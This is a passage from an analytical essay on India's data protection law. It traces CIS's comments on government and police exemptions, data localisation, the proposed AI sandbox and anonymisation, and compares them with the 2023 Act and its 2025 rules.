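The argument about proportionality is harder to answer, because an order under clause 35 could have lifted the penalties, the criminal offences and the regulator's supervision along with the need for consent. An agency tracking a terrorist suspect can't ask for the suspect's consent, but it should still have to secure its files. India's rules on intercepting communications also rest on executive orders, but they are tighter than clause 35 was because a review committee must meet at least every two months and can set an order aside and have the intercepted material destroyed. The 2019 bill provided for "safeguards" in future rules, but Sinha and colleagues found that the clause listing what the government could make rules about didn't include them.

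Justice Srikrishna told *The Economic Times* in December 2019 that the government had removed the safeguards and that the bill could turn India into an "Orwellian state". He wanted judicial oversight of the government's access to data.

The joint parliamentary committee defended the power in 2021 as one for exceptional circumstances, comparable to the limits the Constitution already allows on other freedoms. Its version of the bill let clause 35 override all other laws, but also required a just, fair, reasonable and proportionate procedure. The committee did less about ordinary processing without consent, and The Wire's *What the JPC Report on the Data Protection Bill Gets Right* found the grounds for it as problematic as before. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible for the replacement bill, later asked whether officials should have to seek consent after an earthquake, or police before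 tracing an offender. These are good reasons to waive consent, but they do not explain why an agency should also be free of the duties to protect the data and report a leak.

### The safeguards CIS proposed

CIS accepted that security agencies and the police need exemptions. Its safeguards were meant to limit what each exemption removes:

- **Prior review.** The 2018 comments proposed a commission to examine every request to use the exemptions. The 2020 comments added judicial review of any order exempting an agency.
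- **Retention limits.** Agencies would destroy the data after a fixed period.
- **Later notice.** Agencies would tell people about the processing once this no longer endangered its purpose, and would give them limited rights to see and correct the data.
- **Breach reporting and audits.** Both duties would continue to apply.

The white paper submission had taken a similar position, treating a person's rights as "merely suspended" during an investigation. It also suggested that the data-protection regulator review judges' surveillance orders for proportionality. That would have put a regulator above a court, and the later comments proposed the commission instead.

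CIS wanted the same safeguards for ordinary policing. Section 43 of the 2018 draft allowed an exemption for investigating offences only if the processing was authorised by law, necessary and proportionate. Victims and witnesses kept their rights unless these would prejudice the case, and the police had to delete the data afterwards, except for crime databases. The 2019 bill dropped all these conditions. Sinha and colleagues warned that even a breach of contract might now count as an "offence". That seems unlikely, but the clause did cover the contravention of any law. They asked the government to confine the clause to cognizable offences, the more serious ones for which police can arrest without a warrant.

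### What the 2023 Act and its rules provide

The 2023 Act gives people no right to refuse an automated decision or to have one explained. Yadav (2026) describes the Act as "entirely silent" on automated decision-making and profiling. Its closest provision is section 8(3), which requires personal data to be complete, accurate and consistent if it is likely to be used to make a decision about the person. Deccan Herald's *DPDPA gaps delay privacy promise* points out that this requirement does not let anyone challenge the decision process itself.

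The committee had justified leaving out such rights by citing strong institutional checks and a remedy for victims. The Act weakens both. It does not define harm or provide compensation, and the penalties go to the government. The main check on algorithms is now rule 13 of the 2025 rules, which applies only to "significant" data fiduciaries, the large or risky ones that the government designates. They must carry out an impact assessment and an audit every year and report significant findings to the Data Protection Board. They must also use due diligence to verify that their algorithmic software is not likely to endanger people's rights.

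Rule 13 resembles the committee's accountability framework but is narrower. It covers software for hosting, displaying, storing, sharing and otherwise handling personal data, and does not mention scoring people or making decisions about them. The Board might read the rule broadly, but it would then have to decide which rights a biased model endangers, because the Act contains no right against unfair automated decisions. The rule also does not require a company to show its findings to the people affected.

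In the grain example, section 7 will let the state use a person's data to provide benefits without fresh consent if the person agreed to such use for an earlier benefit or the data is in a government database that the central government has notified. The rules require the data to be "necessary", but not "proportionate", and require reasonable efforts to keep it accurate. The Act's rights of access and correction apply to data that a person consented to share, so the household may have no right under the Act to see or correct a wrong vehicle record that came from a notified database.

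The police get a wider exemption. In December 2025 Microsoft announced that Maharashtra would extend MahaCrimeOS AI, an assistant for police investigators, from 23 stations in Nagpur to all 1,100 in the state. The software helps officers open digital case files, extract information from documents in several languages and find the relevant law. Officers still make the decisions, so even a European-style right against automated decisions might not apply.

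Once section 17(1)(c) takes effect in May 2027, it will exempt this kind of work from most of the Act, because the police process the data to investigate offences. They will not need a government notification or a judge's approval to use the exemption. A witness whose statement the software misreads will have no right under the Act to see or correct the result, and the police will have no duty under section 8(3) to keep it accurate. The exemption will also remove breach reporting and audits, the two duties that CIS most clearly wanted to keep. The police will still have to take reasonable security measures and be responsible for contractors who process data for them, unless the central government notifies the force under section 17(2)(a), which would remove those duties too.

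## Data localisation and other measures to supply data for AI

An exemption lets the police use personal data without consent, but it doesn't help them get data that an American company keeps in the United States. This was one reason the Srikrishna Committee proposed data localisation, a legal duty to store or process data inside the country. The committee also expected localisation to help an Indian AI industry.

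Section 40 of the 2018 draft required every data fiduciary to keep at least one "serving copy" of personal data on a server in India. Companies could process "critical" data only in India, but the draft did not define the term and left the government to name the categories. The government could waive the copying rule on grounds of necessity or the state's strategic interests, though not for sensitive data such as health and financial records.

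Two members of the committee attached dissenting notes to its report. HuffPost India's *Srikrishna Report Dissent Notes Point to High-Stakes Battle to Control Data* (2018) described heavy lobbying by American finance and technology companies against localisation. The government narrowed the rule in 2019.

| Kind of data | 2018 draft | 2019 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data | Copy in India, unless the government waived this | No restriction |
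| Sensitive personal data | Copy in India, with no waiver | Stored in India, but transferable under an approved contract or group scheme, or with government permission |
| Critical personal data | Processed only in India | Processed only in India, except for health or emergency services or where the government allowed a transfer |

In the 2020 comments, Sinha and colleagues welcomed the change for ordinary data. They asked the government to drop the other restrictions and the category of critical data, because companies could not plan around an undefined category that might change often. They also wanted the bill's conditions for transfers to cover ordinary data, so that this data would stay legally protected abroad.

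### Police access, undersea cables and foreign surveillance

In the 2018 comments, Sinha and colleagues count five justifications for localisation in the committee's report, but they describe and answer only four: police access, undersea cables, AI and foreign surveillance.

Indian police usually request data held in the United States through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government collects evidence for another. Sinha and colleagues agreed that this is far too slow. They doubted that a copy in India would help, because the company's home country could still claim jurisdiction and leave the company with conflicting orders. The committee thought local storage would strengthen India's claim in international law, but Sinha and colleagues saw no evidence that a stronger claim would make companies comply. They preferred that India negotiate better treaty terms or an agreement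 under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that allows foreign police to request data directly from American companies. Hickok and Vipul Kharbanda had analysed that law for CIS.

The Reserve Bank of India's rule on payment data suggests that companies comply when a regulator can stop their business. According to the Goethe-Institut, the bank ordered foreign card networks in 2018 to store Indian payment data in India, and later barred Mastercard and American Express, among others, from issuing new cards until they did so. But the bank's leverage came from its control over the companies' licences, and it could have used that control to demand access to records stored abroad. In *Why data localisation might lead to unchecked surveillance*, Pranesh Prakash, who gave input on the 2018 comments, similarly argues that the bank could easily bar Google Pay for refusing it access, whereas the government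 could hardly block every Google service because Google refused a police request.

The committee argued that an enemy could cut India off from data stored overseas by cutting undersea cables. It cited a 2017 report by Rishi Sunak, then a member of the British parliament, on threats to Britain's undersea cables. Sinha and colleagues point out that Sunak recommended protected zones, more landing sites and back-up cables. They also wanted a comparison with the risks to Indian data centres, which India alone would have to protect, whereas many countries share an interest in the cables. A local copy could still keep an essential service running after a cable was cut, which is a reason to require one for payments or electricity, but not for every shopping site.

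Sinha and colleagues argued that localisation could make foreign surveillance easier. Companies would have to use local storage providers, which would face less competition and might have weaker security, and data gathered in one place would attract criminals and intelligence agencies. A simpler objection to the copying rule is that it left the original data abroad, where a foreign agency could still read it. Only the rule for critical data could have kept any data from foreign agencies.

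### Whether local storage would help Indian AI

The committee wanted Indian AI developers, most of them private companies, to be able to use the data stored in the country. Sinha and colleagues replied that it was unclear whether a copy on an Indian server would be available to anyone else.

Suppose a foreign ride-hailing company copies its Indian trip records to a data centre in Mumbai, and a nearby start-up wants to use them to train a model that predicts traffic. The company still controls the copy, and section 40 gave the start-up no right to see it. Even if the company wanted to share the records, purpose limitation might prevent it, because passengers gave their data to get a ride. The start-up needs a sharing agreement or a law that compels sharing, and either would work just as well if the records were stored in Singapore.

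Their second objection was that other countries might pass similar laws and cut Indian start-ups off from foreign data. They were particularly worried about the negotiations on the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asian trade agreement, though India left those talks in November 2019.

CIS's own research supports this objection only in part. *AI in India*, by Sinha, Hickok and Basu, found that start-ups were building prototypes on open datasets from the United States and Europe because India had few good ones. But a localisation law is unlikely to stop anyone from downloading a dataset that its owner has published. The paper also found that these start-ups had to retrain their models on Indian data, because the foreign datasets described different populations. Matching localisation laws abroad would do more harm to an Indian company that needs European records to build a lending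 or medical model to sell in Europe.

Localisation might also help AI indirectly, if it led companies to build data centres whose computing power Indian developers could rent. The 2018 comments don't discuss this possibility. The copying rule would have created little demand for the specialised chips that developers lack for training large models, because storing a copy takes only disks.

### What CIS would keep in India

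In CIS's white paper submission, Sinha opposed a general localisation rule because it would restrict the services available to Indians and make state surveillance easier. But Sinha wanted government data, particularly on critical infrastructure, to stay in India, along with sensitive data held by intelligence agencies, the armed forces and the police. Telecom companies might have to keep a copy of their data in the country. Companies could export sensitive personal data if contracts or similar arrangements kept it protected.

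The 2018 comments likewise favour sector-specific rules, which regulators would write after consulting those affected. A regulator could then weigh the costs in an industry it knows. Sectoral rules would do less to address CIS's complaint that section 40 left major decisions to the executive instead of Parliament, because sectoral regulators also make rules without a parliamentary vote, as the Reserve Bank did for payments.

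CIS's fullest study of the subject is *The Localisation Gambit*, a 2019 white paper by Arindrajit Basu, Hickok and Aditya Singh Chawla. It reviews India's existing and proposed rules, analyses the public statements and submissions of 52 companies, politicians and civil society groups, and compares 18 countries that restrict data flows. The countries' rules differed in strength and in the kinds of data and sectors they covered.

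In *Unpacking policy moves for sovereign control of data in India*, Basu, Hickok and Chawla conclude that India should check that it has secure infrastructure, adequate privacy standards and limits on domestic surveillance before requiring any localisation. They say it should also consider other ways to achieve the same aims, such as using competition law against the dominance of companies like Facebook, or imposing a levy on foreign companies that pay little Indian tax. They name building an AI industry as one of the aims of localisation, but list no alternative way to achieve it.

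Basu and colleagues would accept mandatory local storage for the sectors that would benefit most. All other data could leave India if the receiving country had equivalent privacy and security safeguards and agreed to share data with Indian authorities under standards set by Indian law. Basu and colleagues call this "soft" localisation, but the data-sharing condition could be harder to meet than the copying rule. Read literally, it would stop transfers to the United States until the US government accepted India's terms. The requirement for equivalent safeguards also departs from Sinha's submission of January 2018, which rejected country-by-country assessments as slow and expensive.

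Large Indian companies wanted stricter rules. At an industry congress, Reliance Jio's president, Mathew Oommen, linked national and economic security to where companies store data, according to Inc42's *Data Localisation Need Of The Hour, Urge Telco Leaders*. Reliance and Paytm later defended the parliamentary committee's version of the bill against Google and Meta, arguing that two years was enough time to build the infrastructure, according to Deccan Herald's *Big Tech vs Reliance Industries and Paytm on data localisation row*. These companies presumably stood to gain from a rule that raised their foreign rivals' costs, which is a reason to test their claims but doesn't make them false.

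Independent researchers took a position closer to CIS's. Bailey and Parsheera (2018), in *Data localisation in India*, weighed the effects on civil liberties, government functions and the economy, and found sweeping localisation premature. They also warned India against giving up the option in international agreements. Burman and Sharma (2021), in a study for Carnegie India, argued that keeping data in the country does not always bring the economic and security benefits that supporters claim. Whether a country gains overall depends partly on the rule's aims and the measures it imposes. India's existing rules already vary. Telecom companies may not send subscribers' account information abroad, while payment companies must store data in India but may process it elsewhere.

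### Hickok on data in India's AI strategies

In her 2018 writing on AI policy, Hickok described several ways to give developers data without a general localisation rule. Sinha, Hickok and Basu proposed that the government publish more of its own data. They also suggested "federated access", in which a company lets researchers and developers work with encrypted data without handing over the records. They put accuracy and careful selection ahead of quantity, and advised against depending on centralised data stores.

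A task force set up by the commerce ministry had recommended a data marketplace and described Aadhaar as a collector of reliable data and a repository of Indian data. In *The AI Task Force Report*, Hickok, Mohandas and Barooah objected that the Supreme Court had not yet ruled on Aadhaar's constitutionality, and that a badly designed marketplace could make privacy a right only for those who can afford it. They also called a proposed centre for combining many streams of data in real time "problematic". Their caution about Aadhaar proved sound that September, when the Court upheld most of the system but struck down the provision that let private companies use it.

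NITI Aayog, the government's think tank, published an AI strategy in June 2018. It suggested that companies share data for "social good" and that the government release datasets from the social sector. Abraham, Hickok and colleagues, in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, supported sharing but found no mention of techniques to make it safe, such as anonymisation standards or differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. They wanted the government to be able to stop companies from hoarding user data and building monopolies. They also objected to calling India an "ideal test-bed" for AI when it had no comprehensive privacy law.

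### The AI sandbox and the demand for anonymised data

One of the 2019 bill's two measures to supply data for AI was clause 40, which told the Data Protection Authority to create a sandbox for AI and other new technology. A company whose privacy policy the Authority had certified could apply to join, and the Authority could then relax the rules on consent, purpose, the amount of data collected and how long the company kept it.

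Sinha and colleagues objected in the 2020 comments that the bill confused data sandboxes with regulatory sandboxes. A data sandbox is a secure space where analysts work on a copy of a company's data. A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product on a few customers under lighter rules, and it normally relaxes business requirements such as a bank's minimum capital. Clause 40 would instead have relaxed people's privacy protections, and Sinha and colleagues did not think "fostering innovation" could justify limiting a fundamental right.

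Sinha, Hickok and Basu welcomed both kinds of sandbox in 2018, but the data sandboxes they described held anonymised data, which avoids most of the conflict. The constitutional objection is too broad, because a court could accept innovation as a legitimate aim and still ask whether a trial needed to use real people's data without their consent. A trial that could have used volunteers' data or artificial records instead would fail the proportionality part of the Puttaswamy test.

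Clause 91 of the bill let the government order any data fiduciary to hand over anonymised or other non-personal data for targeting services or making policy. Non-personal data includes traffic counts and machine readings, but the bill did not define the term properly. Sinha and colleagues asked the government to delete the clause and instead sign a separate agreement with each company whose data it wanted.

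Their main worry was anonymisation. The bill defined it as an "irreversible" process, but they argued that no anonymisation is. They cited cases in which researchers worked out American taxi drivers' home addresses and extracted individual health records from anonymised Australian medical bills. Removing names is seldom enough, since someone who knows when and where a person took a few taxi rides may be able to find that person's record and read the rest of it. Having more datasets to compare makes this easier, and clause 91 would have let the government collect them from every company in the country.

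In 2018 the authors suggested dropping "irreversible" from the definition of anonymisation, or borrowing Brazil's test, which asks whether anyone could identify the person using reasonable and available technical means. Brazil's test is more workable, but a dataset that passes it today may fail in five years. They also wanted to exempt researchers from the offence of re-identification if they notified the Authority first and did not disclose the data, since such research exposes weak anonymisation.

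IT for Change's *Treating Data as Commons* argues the opposite, comparing data to roads and electricity, on which the whole economy depends. It supports a government committee, led by Kris Gopalakrishnan, that sought to create legal duties to share data. This is a serious problem for CIS, because a company that can refuse an agreement can keep hoarding its data, which Hickok and her co-authors had wanted the government to prevent. Clause 91 would not have solved the problem either, since it required companies to give data to the government and gave developers no right to it.

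### Transfers and data for AI under the 2023 Act

The 2023 Act dropped the copying rule and the categories of sensitive and critical data. Under section 16, companies may send personal data to any country that the government has not restricted, though stricter rules in other laws still apply. IAPP's *Why de-localizing data helps India's position* favours this arrangement because it allows special safeguards for data such as payments and insurance records. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *A Brief History and Current Trends in Indian Data Localization* criticises the arrangement for making companies follow overlapping rules and guess what the government will restrict next.

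The 2025 rules restored part of the older approach. Rule 13 lets the government, on a committee's advice, bar significant data fiduciaries from sending specified personal data, and traffic data about its movement, abroad. Rule 15 lets it set conditions on making exported data available to foreign states and their agencies. Agrawal (2025), in *Reliance Jio bats for data localisation in IT meet*, reported that Reliance Jio had supported the return of localisation at a consultation on the draft rules. Patel (2025), in *India's data rules on conditional localization blindside cross-border business*, wrote that the final rules force multinationals to prepare for disruption.

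Rule 13 therefore recreates something close to "critical" data for the largest companies, again without defining it. A company could challenge the rule, because section 16 provides for restrictions on particular countries and the Act requires additional duties for significant data fiduciaries to be consistent with its other provisions. The government has not explained the restriction's purpose. Tech Policy Press' *Data Localization* observes that readers have to infer it from the Srikrishna Committee's 2018 report, so CIS's replies to that report still apply.

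The Act contains neither the AI sandbox nor the power to demand anonymised data. It lets the government exempt start-ups from several duties, including those on notice, accuracy and access. For five years after the Act commences, the government can also suspend any provision for any class of company. These powers could relax more rules than the sandbox would have, and they do not require a certified privacy policy.

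For AI, the government now relies mainly on guidelines and datasets that their holders choose to share. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 provide for a coordinating group, an expert committee and a safety institute that would audit and certify systems, according to Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). AIKosh, a public platform the government opened in March 2025, gives developers datasets and models. It resembles the open government data that Sinha, Hickok and Basu asked for in 2018, but it does not oblige the ride-hailing company in Mumbai to share its trip records.
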